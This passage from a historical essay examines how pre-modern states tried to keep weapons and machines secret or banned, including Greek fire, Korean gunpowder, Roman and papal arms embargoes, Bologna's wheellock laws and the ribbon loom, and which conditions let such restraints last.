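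In *Secrecy, technology, and war*, the historian Alex Roland (2017) attributes the secrecy to divided knowledge. In a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *Technologies that we've lost*, he points out that shipwrights built the ships, smiths made the cauldrons, bronze-workers made the tubes, and chemists in the capital's main arsenal brewed the liquid. The men who fired the weapon at sea may never have met any of them. An enemy who captured one of these specialists would have learned only a fraction of the secret. But large shipyards separate their trades anyway, so the division may have protected the secret without being planned for that purpose.

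Emperor Constantine VII Porphyrogenitus wrote *De administrando Imperio*, a tenth-century handbook, for his son, and in it he explained how to refuse foreigners who asked for Greek fire, as they often had. The son was to tell them that an angel had revealed it to Constantine the Great, with orders that Christians should make it only in their capital and never send it or teach it to another nation. Anyone who gave it away, even an emperor, would lose his office, suffer anathema and deserve a cruel death.

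The history is false, since Constantine the Great died more than three centuries before anyone used Greek fire. The emperor recommended similar excuses for refusing crowns and royal marriages, and he admitted that earlier emperors had broken the rule on marriages. His text is therefore good evidence of a policy of refusal but poor evidence of a law that courts enforced. He also told a story that would have been a useful warning whether or not it was true, in which a governor sold some of the fire to foreigners for a large bribe and was then consumed by fire from heaven at a church door.

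### How long the secret held

In 812 the Bulgarians captured the Black Sea port of Mesembria, 36 siphons for spraying Greek fire and a large stock of the liquid. The Bulgarian historian Georgi Nikolov cautiously argued that the Bulgarians learned the secret of the weapon this way. Kokoszko and Leszka disagree, noting that no source mentions Bulgarians using it for at least 170 years afterwards. Smelling or handling the liquid might have revealed its main ingredients, but not their proportions, the right temperature or when to open the valve. Modern scholars have also struggled to rebuild the device.

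The capture is a weaker test of the secret than it seems. The Bulgarians had no navy at the time, so they would have had little use for bulky ship's equipment even if a prisoner had explained how it worked.

The Arabs are a better test, since they had large fleets and strong reason to copy the weapon. Some scholars think they learned to use it in the 830s, allegedly from Euphemios, a Byzantine commander in Sicily. A ninth-century Latin manuscript describes Saracens (the Christian term for Muslims) fighting at sea with a furnace at the front of the ship, a copper vessel over it and a bronze tube that sprayed the vessel's contents at the enemy. Kokoszko and Leszka use this text as evidence of the ingredients, but conclude that it is uncertain whether anyone except the Byzantines mastered the weapon. If the text describes real Arab practice, the empire's main rival had a working version within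 about 160 years. But the writer may have heard about the device second-hand and credited it to the wrong side, and other evidence describes the Arabs throwing similar mixtures in pots instead.

Rivals could also make Greek fire less useful without copying it. They learned to stay out of its short range and to protect their ships with felt or hides soaked in vinegar. When Byzantine ships threw fire at the Bulgarian fortress of Vidin in 1002 or 1003, the defenders knew how to put it out.

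Keeping Greek fire secret also protected the emperor from his own subjects. The central fleet used it to defeat rebel fleets in 727 and in the civil war of 821 to 823. An emperor who let provincial commanders make it would have armed the men most likely to replace him. Coşgel and colleagues' theory that rulers protect their own power therefore explains the secrecy about as well as fear of the Arabs does.

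### Whether secrecy lost the recipe

Southern Cross University repeats the popular claim that the recipe for Greek fire was so secret that it died with the Byzantine Empire in 1453. Gizmodo dates the loss to 1204 or earlier and attributes it to the violent overthrow of emperors, which could have killed the few people who knew the whole secret. That explanation relies on a tradition, doubted by most historians, that only the ruling dynasty and a family called Lampros knew the recipe.

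Kokoszko and Leszka offer more ordinary reasons. References to the weapon become rarer around the time of the Fourth Crusade, whose army took Constantinople in 1204. By then the Byzantine fleet had declined, and the empire was losing access to the places its ingredients came from. No report mentions Greek fire during the crusaders' siege of 1203, when the city badly needed it.

The Byzantines probably stopped using Greek fire because they had few ships left to carry it. They had kept the method secret, so it was lost once they stopped using it. If foreign navies had known the method, one of them would probably have continued to use it. Writing the method down might not have preserved it. A recipe appeared in the *Book of Fires*, a Latin work of the late thirteenth century, but nobody could reproduce the weapon's full effect from it.

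### Gunpowder in Korea

In the 1370s Korea faced constant raids by pirates from Japan, which *The General of Goryeo* calls the kingdom's worst military crisis in those years. Ch'oe Musŏn, an official, believed gunpowder was the best defence, but nobody in Korea knew how to make it. According to his obituary in the royal annals for 1395, he questioned Chinese merchants until he found one who knew something about it, then took the man home and learned from him for several weeks. It then took Ch'oe several years to persuade the government, which made him head of a new office for gunpowder weapons.

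In 1374 the Hongwu emperor offered to have gunpowder mixed in China for the Koreans if they delivered the saltpetre and sulphur, which would have kept the method in Chinese hands. According to Ch'oe's obituary, the plan failed because a merchant passed the method on. The obituary was written to honour Ch'oe and may give him too much of the credit, but its account is plausible, because a merchant could carry the method in his head.

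Surprise made the new weapons especially effective. In 1380 a Japanese fleet of 300 ships bunched together to fight, not knowing that the Koreans had cannon, and Ch'oe's guns destroyed it.

Korea then tried to keep its own knowledge of gunpowder from Japan. In 1426 the court stopped coastal districts from making saltpetre because it feared that Japanese visitors would learn how. In 1448 King Sejong sent his commanders an illustrated manual on guns and gunpowder, now lost, with orders to guard it closely and keep it away from clerks.

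Japan did not take up gunmaking on a large scale until the Portuguese brought matchlocks in 1543, more than 160 years after Ch'oe's office opened. Korean secrecy may be only part of the reason. Japanese traders and pirates also dealt with Chinese merchants and could have found a teacher as Ch'oe did. Japan had plenty of sulphur and sold some to Korea, but it had little natural saltpetre, so gunpowder was harder to make there even for people who knew the recipe.

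The secrecy did not protect Korea in the end. The Japanese armies that invaded in 1592 carried matchlocks, which had reached Japan by a different route and were better than the weapon the Koreans had been guarding.

### What a captured gun could teach

The spread of the matchlock shows that having a weapon was not always enough to copy it. On Tanegashima, smiths struggled with the screw thread that closed the rear end of the barrel until a foreign smith taught them to cut it, a year after the first guns arrived. Chinese workshops already had muskets, but they mastered the Japanese type of lock only after a Ming commander captured a Japanese gun expert in 1548.

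Korean craftsmen had the most trouble copying the matchlock. In the later sixteenth century they cast bronze guns that imitated the proportions of a matchlock barrel, and one 1587 model also copied its eight-sided shape. They produced exact copies only in the following century, after Japanese and Chinese experts had joined their workshops.

In each country, makers could imitate the visible parts of the gun but needed a skilled person for the rest. A state that wanted to delay its rivals therefore had more reason to guard its craftsmen than to worry about every lost weapon. The delay could still be very short. It lasted a year in Japan, and Beijing copied its captured Portuguese-style guns just as quickly.

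### Roman laws against arming the barbarians

Late Roman emperors could not keep swords and armour secret, because smiths made them on both sides of the frontier, so they tried to stop the trade in them. Justinian's law code, published in the sixth century, collects their rules under a title that *The Civil Law* translates as "What property should not be exported". One rule, from the reign of Valentinian I, forbade anyone to take wine, oil or fish sauce to the barbarians, even as a sample. Costa (2025), in *Gustus*, calls it the most comprehensive restriction on trade with barbarians to survive from the period. Some scholars date it to 373, when the general who received it left to fight a revolt in Africa. If they are right, he could not have enforced it on the northern frontier.

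Marcian, emperor from 450 to 457, issued the main law on weapons, which is the subject of a Polish study, *Konstytucja Marcjana o zakazie sprzedaży broni do Barbaricum (C. 4,41,2)* (2021). He forbade the sale of armour, shields, bows, swords or any other weapons to foreign barbarians, including envoys to Constantinople. He also banned the sale of iron, worked or unworked. Offenders faced death and the loss of all their property, because arming barbarians was close to treason.

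An earlier law protected knowledge of shipbuilding. In 419 Honorius and Theodosius II released men who had been jailed for teaching barbarians to build ships, a skill previously unknown to them. The emperors did so because the bishop of Chersonesus, a Roman port in Crimea, had asked for mercy, but they threatened anyone who did the same in future with death. The law is unusually good evidence of enforcement, since officials had evidently caught the offenders. It also shows that the knowledge had already reached the barbarians when the emperors issued the law.

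The government then tightened its controls at the ports. A law of 420 barred a ship from leaving until its owner or merchant had declared its destination before local officials and stated that it carried no illicit goods. In 539 Justinian allowed only state arsenals to make weapons and forbade their craftsmen to sell to private buyers. He said he wanted to stop his subjects from killing one another, but a state monopoly would also have made smuggling harder.

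Barbarian rulers got what they wanted in other ways. The Vandals captured Carthage in 439, with its harbour and shipyards, and their fleet was raiding Sicily the next year. In about 562 envoys of the Avars, a people newly arrived near the Danube, bought weapons in Constantinople itself, although Marcian had forbidden sales to envoys. Justinian had a general take the weapons back as the envoys travelled home. In the 580s the Avars captured a Roman soldier named Busas, and when his own side refused to ransom him he taught them to build a siege engine. Some years later the king of the Lombards, who ruled much of Italy and was beyond the reach of Constantinople's laws, sent the Avars shipwrights.

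### Frankish mail and swords

Charlemagne's Franks made some of the best weapons in Europe, and in 779 he forbade anyone to sell mail coats outside the kingdom. An older Frankish law code valued a mail coat at twelve gold coins, as much as six oxen, so merchants had good reason to ignore the ban. In 805 he tried to stop the trade at the eastern frontier. He named the places beyond which merchants could not go, among them Magdeburg and Regensburg, and put an official in charge of each. Merchants caught with weapons or mail for sale lost all their goods. Half went to the palace, and the officials shared the other half with whoever had found the weapons.

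The reward gave frontier officials a reason to search wagons, though a merchant could still outbid it with a share of his profit. By 864 Charlemagne's grandson Charles the Bald had raised the penalty to death for anyone who supplied mail, weapons or horses to the Vikings. He complained in his edict that his subjects were selling these things for profit or handing them over as ransom. The earlier penalty, loss of cargo, would not have deterred a family trying to buy back a captive.

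Archaeologists have found about 170 swords marked with the name Ulfberht, probably that of a Frankish maker, and most of them come from outside the Frankish realm. That share exaggerates how many left the realm, because pagans in Scandinavia still buried men with their swords and the Franks mostly did not. Some of the swords may have left as loot or gifts. Many have misspelled inscriptions and are probably imitations, so foreign smiths were soon copying the name, though they did not always match the quality of the steel.

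### Sulphur and saltpetre in Song China

The Song dynasty, which ruled China from 960 to 1279, tried to control the ingredients of gunpowder. In 1067 it forbade people in two northern frontier regions to sell sulphur or saltpetre to foreigners. The main threat was the Liao, a rival empire to the north. In 1076, border officials reported that the Liao were drilling with incendiary weapons and sending buyers to Song border markets for both materials. The officials asked for larger rewards for informers.

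Materials are easier to control than a recipe because an army needs a constant supply of them, but the Song had no monopoly on saltpetre or sulphur. Saltpetre forms in the soil of the dry north. Sulphur came from fewer places, but the Song court ordered a large purchase from Japan in 1084, and other buyers could have gone there too.

The Song lost whatever advantage remained when the Jurchen, who had overthrown the Liao, captured the Song capital, Kaifeng, in 1127 and acquired its stores and craftsmen. In 1221 the Jurchen were throwing iron bombs at a Song city. The ban may have slowed the Liao, but within sixty years it had failed against the Jurchen.

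Gunpowder took longer to travel west. According to Kokoszko and Leszka, there is no evidence of saltpetre in Europe or the Near East before the thirteenth century. Arabic writers called it "Chinese snow", so they had some idea where the knowledge came from. Distance probably explains the delay better than the ban, which covered sales across a land frontier thousands of miles away.

### The popes and the galleys

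In 1179 the Third Lateran Council excommunicated Christians who supplied Saracens with arms, iron or timber for galleys, or who served as captains or pilots on their ships. It told Christian rulers to confiscate the offenders' property, allowed captors to keep offenders as slaves, and told churches in ports to repeat the excommunication often. The Fourth Lateran Council renewed these penalties in 1215 and extended them to people who sold ships to Saracens or advised them on war machines.

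The popes had banned the sale of goods that Egypt, the strongest Muslim power on the Mediterranean, needed from abroad. It had little iron and hardly any timber fit for large ships. The merchants who could supply them were Christians, but in the mid-1170s Saladin, the sultan of Egypt, boasted in a letter to the caliph that Venetians, Pisans and Genoese were bringing him weapons that Muslims used against Christians.

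Venice told Pope Innocent III in 1198 that its people could not survive without trade. He let them sell ordinary goods to Egypt but not war materials. After the crusaders lost Acre, their last major stronghold in the Holy Land, in 1291, the papacy tried to ban all trade with Egypt. By the 1340s it was selling licences to trade in ordinary goods, and merchants who had broken the rules could often buy absolution with a share of their profits, so the ban worked partly as a tax.

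The ban may have helped keep Egypt weak at sea, where its fleets seldom matched those of the Italian cities. But Egypt's rulers were cavalrymen who put little effort into their navy, and they captured Acre by land. In the 1580s, Protestant merchants from England, where the pope no longer had authority, were selling the Ottomans tin and scrap bell metal for casting guns.

### What helped a secret last

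The table compares the measures. The durations are rough, because a rival may have had a weapon for years before any surviving source mentions it.

| Measure | Who could pass it on | Where the material came from | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byzantine secrecy about Greek fire | A few state craftsmen and crews | Oil seeps near the Black Sea | About 160 years against the Arabs, perhaps over 500 |
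| Korean secrecy towards Japan | State gunmakers and saltpetre-makers | Local soil, with some sulphur from Japan | Over 160 years |
| Roman law on shipbuilding | Any coastal shipwright | Timber from many regions | Already broken in 419 |
| Roman and Frankish bans on arms sales | Merchants, soldiers, smiths | Iron from many regions | Never complete |
| Song ban on gunpowder ingredients | Border traders | Northern soil, fewer sources of sulphur | Under evasion by 1076, overtaken in 1127 |
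| Papal ban on war materials | Merchants of rival ports | Timber and iron, both scarce in Egypt | Never complete |

The two secrets lasted longer than any of the export bans, mainly because fewer people could break them. The state was also the only customer for Greek fire, so no merchant lost income by keeping the secret, whereas Venetian shippers and Frankish arms dealers lost money every year they obeyed the bans. A ruler could reduce those losses by licensing sales to friendly buyers, as Venice did with Brescian guns, but then he had to trust the buyers not to resell.

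A rival's need for scarce materials helped a state less than one might expect. Egypt's shortage of timber gave the popes more leverage than the Song had with saltpetre, but the popes did not own the forests or command the ships that carried the timber. The Tokugawa controls on Kunitomo's gunsmiths had a similar weakness, because Sakai also made guns.

Difficulty of use may have protected Greek fire more than any law did. Anyone could pick up a sword and use it, but the siphon that sprayed Greek fire was dangerous and probably useless without a trained crew. The matchlock fell between the two, because anyone could learn to fire it but copying it took a craftsman's help.

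On this evidence, states delayed their rivals more often than they stopped them. Failures may look more common in the surviving records than they were, since a ban that worked perfectly would have left few complaints. The delays lasted from a year to several centuries, and no ruler could have known in advance how long his would last. A ruler who gave up a weapon in the hope that his rivals would never obtain it would have taken a large risk. To have any chance of catching up if they did, he would also have had to keep his own experts at work, which the Byzantines failed to do once their fleet declined.

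## What happened to bans where power was divided

A European ruler who banned a weapon or a machine usually had neighbours who went on using it. His ban applied only within his own borders, and he could lose soldiers, taxes or trade by enforcing it. Popes, princes and town councils risked these losses when they banned the crossbow, the wheellock and the ribbon loom. No Mamluk sultan of Egypt banned guns, although writers often include the Mamluks among these cases, saying that their horsemen scorned guns and lost their empire as a result.

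### One sentence against bowmen

Canon 29 of the Second Lateran Council threatened bowmen with anathema in a single sentence and assigned nobody to enforce the ban. Other canons from the council were more practical. In the translation hosted by Fordham University, canon 12 limited fighting to the days between sunrise on Monday and sunset on Wednesday, and banned it entirely in seasons such as Advent. A bishop had to warn an offender three times, excommunicate him and write to the neighbouring bishops. Any bishop who readmitted the man risked his own rank. Canon 18 required arsonists to repay their victims and spend a year serving God in Jerusalem or Spain.

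Historians disagree about what the bishops wanted. H. J. Schroeder, who published that translation in 1937, thought the canon referred to tournaments in which men shot for a wager. This is hard to believe, because canon 14 already condemned tournaments and set a separate penalty, the loss of Christian burial for anyone killed in one. The canon's words "against Christians" would also be an odd way to describe a shooting match.

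Matthew Strickland's *War and Chivalry*, in a passage quoted on History Stack Exchange, offers a better explanation. The bishops were extending the Church's existing limits on warfare to all the missile weapons that killed so many Christian soldiers, not reacting to a frightening invention, since the crossbow was far from new in 1139. Marek (2023), in *Zakaz używania łuku i kuszy w średniowiecznej myśli Kościoła katolickiego o wojnie*, also thinks the main purpose was to limit war itself. But he finds that medieval theologians and lawyers exempted "just war" from the ban. This exemption left the ban with very little force, because few kings thought their own wars unjust.

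There is no good evidence that the canon reduced the use of either weapon. Strickland finds archers and crossbowmen throughout the armies of the Norman and Angevin kings of England, and concludes that commanders ignored the canon because the weapons worked so well. Richard I of England and Philip Augustus of France both employed crossbowmen in large numbers. Strickland's evidence contradicts some older histories, which claim that England gave up the crossbow until Richard brought it back, and that Richard's death from a crossbow wound was a punishment for his impiety. In 1215, Magna Carta required King John to send home his foreign crossbowmen. It did not ban crossbows, although one military encyclopedia claims it did.

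One king, Conrad III of Germany, is supposed to have obeyed the ban. In a 1961 article for *The Nation* titled "Unilateral Disarmament: 1139 A.D.", Jack Rothman wrote that Conrad kept crossbows out of his armies for thirteen years while trying to persuade other powers to do the same, but that he failed and his soldiers were using them again by 1152. If this were true, it would be the clearest medieval case of a ruler abandoning restraint because his rivals would not join him. But Conrad died in 1152, so the thirteen years may just be the time between the 1139 council and his death. The story is also suspiciously convenient, because Rothman was writing during a debate about nuclear disarmament.

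### Bologna's long argument with the handgun

Courts and police backed the wheellock bans, which spread from state to state without a treaty. After Styria, the Habsburg lands and Ferrara, Sicily had banned small wheellocks by 1530 and Milan had banned wheellocks by 1538, according to passages from Catherine Fletcher's book quoted in Reason. Venice banned short handguns in 1532 because people were hiding them under their clothes, and had to publish the law again in 1545. Neighbouring rulers could easily agree on the bans because their armies mostly used matchlocks and so lost little.

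Enough records survive from Bologna, a city in the Papal States, to show how such a ban worked from year to year. Tryner (2024), in *‘The Rascal with his fire stick’*, traces the city's gun laws through proclamations and court papers. In 1530 a man caught with a prohibited weapon by day was fined five gold ducats and given three pulls of the cord, a torture in which officers hoisted him by a rope. The fine doubled at night, and it also doubled for anyone carrying a gun. The authorities then spent decades closing gaps in their rules.

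| Year | What Bologna's authorities ordered |
|---|---|
| 1522 | Banned small handguns in the city |
| 1530 | Cancelled every weapons licence, written or spoken, then listed new exemptions |
| 1544 | Told people with unofficial licences to report who had issued them |
| 1550 | Singled out short wheellocks for a ban |
| 1555 | Acted against small matchlocks that people could conceal |
| 1561 | Banned small guns without wheellocks, "hidden in various ways" |
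| 1562 | Set the death penalty for shooting at another person with any gun |

Gunsmiths and their customers evidently adapted to each legal definition. When the law banned only short wheellocks, people carried small guns with other locks, so the authorities had to keep widening the ban.

Exemptions did more damage to the ban. The order of 1530 exempted people travelling out of the city, some officials and notables and their families, and soldiers paid by the government. Francesco Guicciardini, the historian who became governor in 1531, tried to regain control by revoking all existing licences at least three times in his first few years. But he too had to let some groups carry weapons, because Bologna's leading families regarded an armed escort as part of their honour and a governor sent by the pope needed their support.

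Each exemption also made the next one harder to refuse. In 1566 applicants obtained licences to carry weapons, even into the city, by saying they were in danger from bandits. Bandits by then favoured the wheellock, so a traveller without a gun was at a disadvantage. Fletcher reports that one Venetian official believed wider ownership of weapons had reduced killings around Brescia. An anonymous treatise, probably from the 1570s, however, denied that guns were much use for self-defence. By 1614 the government had come to rely on armed villagers to keep the order that the gun laws were meant to protect. A proclamation that year ordered Bolognese peasants to keep at least one loaded gun at home as a check on bandits and unruly nobles.

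The police had practical reasons to worry about the guns they had failed to keep out. In May 1561 Sancto Palantieri attacked a man in the market of Castel Bolognese, a town about 40 kilometres from Bologna, and walked to the gate with a wheellock. The guards, who had only polearms, opened it. One of them told the court that they would not have done so for a man with any other weapon.

Rulers also needed subjects who could shoot. Bologna arrested two militiamen in 1571 for taking a gun home, but militias were one of the main ways ordinary men learned to use firearms. The same conflict existed north of the Alps. According to the Leiden Medievalists Blog's *a good guy with a sword*, German towns were more likely to fine a citizen for failing to produce a working weapon than for owning an illegal one. In Bohemia, a law of 1500 forbade hunting with guns, but it did so little to prevent violence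 that forty-two representatives of the lords, knights and towns drew up much fuller rules in 1523 (Nicholson 2010, *Between Menace and Utility*).

### Why the gunmakers kept working

A government that wanted fewer guns could have targeted the workshops that made them. Italian gunmaking was concentrated around the town of Gardone in Valtrompia, a valley near Brescia under Venetian rule, so that was the obvious place to start. Fletcher (2022), in *Agents of firearms supply in sixteenth-century Italy*, cites a Venetian governor who counted eight furnaces and forty forges in the valley in 1562, making 25,000 guns a year for export. Ten years later, during a war with the Ottomans, another official reported output of 300 guns a day.

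Only the popes tried to ban gunmaking, and only briefly. Inkstick Media's *Drilling Down*, in its account of Fletcher's research, notes that they could claim a moral authority that other rulers lacked. But their own armies bought guns from Brescia. In 1547 the Papal States obtained a licence to buy 3,000 arquebuses, guns fired from the shoulder, and in 1571 they ordered another 1,500. A ban on gunmaking in papal territory could do little about guns from a valley that the pope did not rule and whose weapons he needed.

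Venice ruled the valley and did not want to close its gun industry. Venetian armies needed many guns in wartime but few in peacetime, so the makers had to sell abroad to stay in business between wars. Fletcher argues that the laws of the 1530s and 1540s targeted users rather than makers and merchants because every Italian state might suddenly need more weapons. Fear of a better-armed neighbour therefore kept states from banning gunmaking in the first place.

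Venice wanted to control who bought the guns, and even this was difficult. In 1528 an agent acting for Milan received a licence for 200 arquebuses, but officials let him take only 70. The next year the doge, Venice's head of state, ordered 200 for the city itself, received 154, and forbade exports to anyone else. Officials at Brescia held a deposit from exporters until the Venetian arsenal confirmed that every gun had arrived. But in 1531 Venice ordered the arrest of two former gate constables who had been letting smugglers take guns and wheat out of Brescia. In 1554 an agent who had come to buy armour found the workshops nearly empty because private merchants had bought the stock.

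The craftsmen could leave too. Venetian officials were already worrying about departing gunmakers in 1505. In 1542 Cosimo de' Medici, duke of Florence, tried to hire the Brescian master Battista del Chino, and by 1551 had him under contract for 900 arquebuses and 100 muskets a year. In 1548 Venice refused to let another man take a group of masters to Florence, and threatened to confiscate the property of any who had already gone and did not return. Cosimo had still hired a second Brescian master by 1560, to make guns at Pistoia. Venice could seize only the property these men left behind, and any prince with money could still use their years of training.

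This gave the gunmakers considerable bargaining power, and they negotiated as a group to keep their old tax privileges and be excused from militia drill. In 1553 the Venetian governor Cattarino Zen complained that in their district even the women carried two wheellocks, one in the hand and one in the belt. He was probably exaggerating, since he also called them "untameable overbearing Lutherans". But Venice's law against short guns clearly had little force in the place that made them.

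Some political thinkers concluded that the spread of guns required an international solution, as Fletcher reports. Their reasoning was sound, since if Venice alone had closed its workshops, Florence would have hired the gunmakers and Venice would have lost both the trade and its wartime supply. A joint ban would have removed that danger only if every state with iron, charcoal and money had joined. The states would also have had to trust one another's inspections, in a century when France and Spain fought over Italy for decades. A treaty on the small wheellock was more promising, since so many states had already banned the gun separately, but they struggled to enforce their bans at home, and a treaty would not have helped with that.

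### The ribbon loom

On an ordinary loom, a weaver made one ribbon at a time. The ribbon loom, also called the Dutch loom or ribbon mill, worked several shuttles at once, so one person could weave a dozen or more ribbons together. It required less skill than the older looms, and the ribbon-makers' guilds hated it for the reasons Mokyr gives.

Histories of the ribbon loom usually begin with the alleged murder of its inventor. In a book printed in Venice in 1636, the Italian abbot Secondo Lancellotti cited Anton Möller of Danzig, who had seen a machine there about fifty years earlier that wove four to six pieces at once. According to Lancellotti, the city's rulers feared that the machine would put many people out of work, so they suppressed it and had the inventor secretly strangled or drowned. Karl Marx repeated the story in *Capital* (1867), but he dated Lancellotti's book to 1579, four years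 before Lancellotti was born. Other writers have confused Möller, who reported the machine, with the murdered inventor.

The murder is probably a legend. Lancellotti wrote half a century later and far from Danzig. He did not name the dead man and was unsure how he had died. The story also resembles Petronius's tale of the beheaded glassworker. A ban in Danzig is more believable, since other towns certainly banned the loom, but the evidence for it comes from the same passage in Lancellotti.

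The later bans are better documented, and Marx lists many of them. In Leiden, protests by ribbon-weavers led the town council to prohibit the loom. The States General, the assembly that governed the Dutch Republic, restricted it in several decrees and then allowed it with conditions in 1661. Cologne banned it in 1676, and Hamburg's senate had one burned in public. In 1685 Emperor Leopold I prohibited it throughout the Holy Roman Empire, the union of several hundred German principalities and towns.

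The emperor had few officials of his own in those territories and depended on princes and town councils to carry out his edict. Charles VI renewed it in 1719, eight years into his reign. That is late for a routine renewal, so he was more likely responding to people who were using the loom despite the ban.

Meanwhile the loom was spreading where the emperor had no authority. In the late 1660s Emanuel Hoffmann, a Basel merchant, brought one home from the Netherlands. The local ribbon-makers protested, but Basel's council, whose members included merchants, let the business grow. The Swiss had been formally independent of the Empire since 1648, so the edict of 1685 did not bind them. Merchants placed looms in the cottages of villagers around the city, and by the late eighteenth century there were more than 2,000. English weavers also fought the loom, and rioters in London burned some in 1675.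 But Wadsworth and Mann report in *The Cotton Trade and Industrial Lancashire* (1931) that the parish of Manchester had at least 1,500 looms by 1750.

Basel's success put pressure on the places that had kept the ban. A German town could keep the loom out, but its weavers could still lose customers to cheap ribbon made elsewhere. Banning imports as well would have meant searching pedlars' packs for something light, valuable and easy to hide. A council that kept the ban therefore risked losing the jobs it had meant to save and the taxes ribbon-makers paid. Saxony openly permitted the loom in 1765. This pressure did not depend on invasion. It is the same mechanism as in Mokyr's account of Europe, where guilds could block an invention in one place but not everywhere.

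### The Mamluks and the handgun

The Mamluks were soldiers whom earlier rulers had bought as slaves and trained as cavalry. They governed Egypt and Syria from 1250 until the Ottoman conquest of 1516–17. In *Gunpowder and Firearms in the Mamluk Kingdom* (1956), the historian David Ayalon blamed their defeat on their attitude to guns. They had used cannon in sieges since the fourteenth century, but handguns were awkward to fire from horseback. To adopt handguns on a large scale, they would have had to fight on foot, giving up the riding and archery on which their status rested.

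Ayalon showed that the sultans tried to get around this resistance by giving handguns to outsiders. In the 1490s the young sultan al-Nasir Muhammad armed a unit of black slaves, and in 1498 his own mamluks attacked it and forced him to give it up. Around 1510 Sultan Qansuh al-Ghawri created another unit of gunners, who had lower pay and standing than the mamluks. He probably had to recruit them from outside the elite, because he relied on the mamluks to stay in power and couldn't easily order them to dismount.

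The Ottoman sultan Selim I defeated al-Ghawri at Marj Dabiq in Syria in August 1516 and al-Ghawri's successor, Tuman Bay, at Raydaniyya near Cairo the following January. On Ayalon's account, this is the starkest case of rivals punishing a society for refusing a weapon. In a famous scene by Ibn Zunbul, who wrote decades later and embellished his history with heroic dialogue, a captured Mamluk tells Selim that guns are a coward's weapon, which even a woman could use to stop any number of men.

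Robert Irwin challenged Ayalon's explanation in *Gunpowder and Firearms in the Mamluk Sultanate Reconsidered* (2004), partly because Ayalon relied on Ibn Zunbul. The defeat had other causes. At Marj Dabiq the governor of Aleppo deserted with his wing of the army, and al-Ghawri died on the field. Many of al-Ghawri's gunners were away in the Red Sea and Yemen with a fleet he had sent against the Portuguese. Tuman Bay had plenty of cannon at Raydaniyya, but they were dug into fixed positions and the Ottomans went round them. Egypt also had to import most of the metal for its guns, a weakness that the popes had tried to exploit with their embargoes.

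After these corrections, Ayalon's claim is narrower but still persuasive. An elite resisted one weapon, which made the army weaker than it could have been. But the ruler wanted guns and only part of his army failed to adopt them, so the case cannot show what happens to a ruler who bans them. Contempt for firearms also explains less than the difficulty of using them on horseback. Once better locks had given horsemen guns they could use in the saddle, Mamluk cavalry did carry them, and those who fought Napoleon in 1798 had carbines and several pistols each.

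### Bans that lasted for decades

Some local bans held up much better than the general history suggests. Bologna was still enforcing its gun laws half a century after passing the first of them. In December 1566 its officials measured a man's wheellock and released him because it met the legal minimum length. The same year they arrested and tortured another man whose gun was too short, and in 1576 a man caught with an unlicensed wheellock had to deposit 100 scudi. The city also punished suppliers, hanging one man in 1549 for trafficking in short weapons and another in 1560 over a short carbine.

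This seems to have affected behaviour. In the court records Tryner studied, people treated carrying a knife or sword in the street as unremarkable, but they seem to have been less willing to carry guns within the walls, where the penalties were higher. Guns were also not yet the usual weapon in violent crime. Part of the reason may be that wheellocks were expensive and unreliable. But cost would also have deterred people in the countryside, who described carrying a gun as normal.

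Bologna could keep its ban because it was narrow and because the city had walls and gates where officers could search people. The militia kept its matchlocks and hunters kept their long guns. A ban on all guns would have brought the government into conflict with its own soldiers and with the neighbours who sold it weapons. But the ban's narrowness also limited what it could achieve, since a man could legally own a wheellock in the country, hide it under a cloak and carry it into town past a careless guard.

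The loom bans were also cheap to enforce because ribbon-makers had a strong incentive to report a neighbour with a forbidden machine, so a town needed few inspectors of its own. Saxony did not openly allow the loom until 1765, eighty years after the first imperial edict, although some weavers may have been using it quietly before then. By 1765 Basel's merchants had been building up their business for almost a century. Saxony's delay mainly hurt buyers, who paid more for ribbon, and workers whom a larger trade might have employed, and neither group had a guild to complain on its behalf.

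## Which conditions made restraint possible

Political unity and a lack of rivals do not fully explain restraint. Bologna enforced its wheellock ban for half a century although armed states surrounded it. The Ming court had no equal among its neighbours, yet it could not stop its subjects from sailing. The table compares the seven main cases.

"Isolation" means that outsiders and their goods had trouble reaching the realm. "Rivals" are powers, inside or outside the realm, that could have benefited if the ruler went without the technology.

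| Case | Evidence for an order | Enforcement | Measured effect | Isolation | Control of production | Rivals | Ruler's stake | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokugawa guns | Strong | Real but uneven | Orders at Sakai fell by nearly nine-tenths; share due to the controls unknown | High from 1639 | Partial | None active from 1638 to 1853 | Fear of armed commoners and lords | Rearmament after 1853 |
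| Ming state voyages | Strong | Complete | No voyages after 1433 | Low | Full, through the treasury | Mongols on land, none at sea | Control of public money | Nobody revived them |
| Ming private shipping | Strong | Weak in most periods | Smuggling continued; volume unknown | Low | Very little | Pirates, but no rival navy before the Portuguese | Security and trade revenue | Partly legalized in 1567 |
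| Ottoman printing | Weak for a general ban | Unknown before 1727 | Unknown | Low | Unknown | Many | Possibly the support of religious scholars | Permission for a Muslim press in 1727 |
| Crossbow | Strong | None known | None found | None | None | Many | Limiting war among Christians | Commanders ignored it |
| Small wheellock | Strong | Real in Bologna, mostly unknown elsewhere | Not measured; apparently fewer guns in Bologna's streets | None | Little | Many | Public order | Exemptions multiplied; end unknown |
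| Ribbon loom | Strong for several towns | Guilds had reason to help; extent unknown | Unknown | None | Little | Many, mainly in trade | Peace with the guilds | Saxony allowed it in 1765; elsewhere mostly unknown |

Ottoman printing cannot be used to test these conditions, because nobody has shown that a general ban existed. Official permission for Müteferrika's press in the eighteenth century also changed little at first. Ami Ayalon writes in *The Arabic Print Revolution* that printing in the empire's Turkish- and Arabic-speaking regions began in earnest only in the nineteenth century.

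Of the other six cases, only the halt to the Ming voyages succeeded completely. The controls on Tokugawa guns, wheellocks and ribbon looms worked in part, for decades at a time. The bans on the crossbow and on private Chinese shipping failed.

### Testing the conditions

Geographic isolation was neither necessary nor sufficient for restraint. Of the four restraints that worked at least partly, only Japan's was in an isolated country, and Japan was just as much an island in the 1570s, when its warlords were buying guns as fast as they could.

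The two Ming cases make the cleanest comparison in the table because they involve the same government, coast and neighbours. The court could end its own voyages but not private trade. Political unity cannot explain the difference, because China was unified in both cases. The most likely explanation is control of the ships, since the treasury paid for the great fleet but not for the merchants' junks. The ban on private trade also worked better in its early decades. *Maritime Exclusion Policy in Ming China and Chosŏn Korea, 1368-1450* (Siu, 2022) reports that the Ming military was then strong enough to control the open sea.

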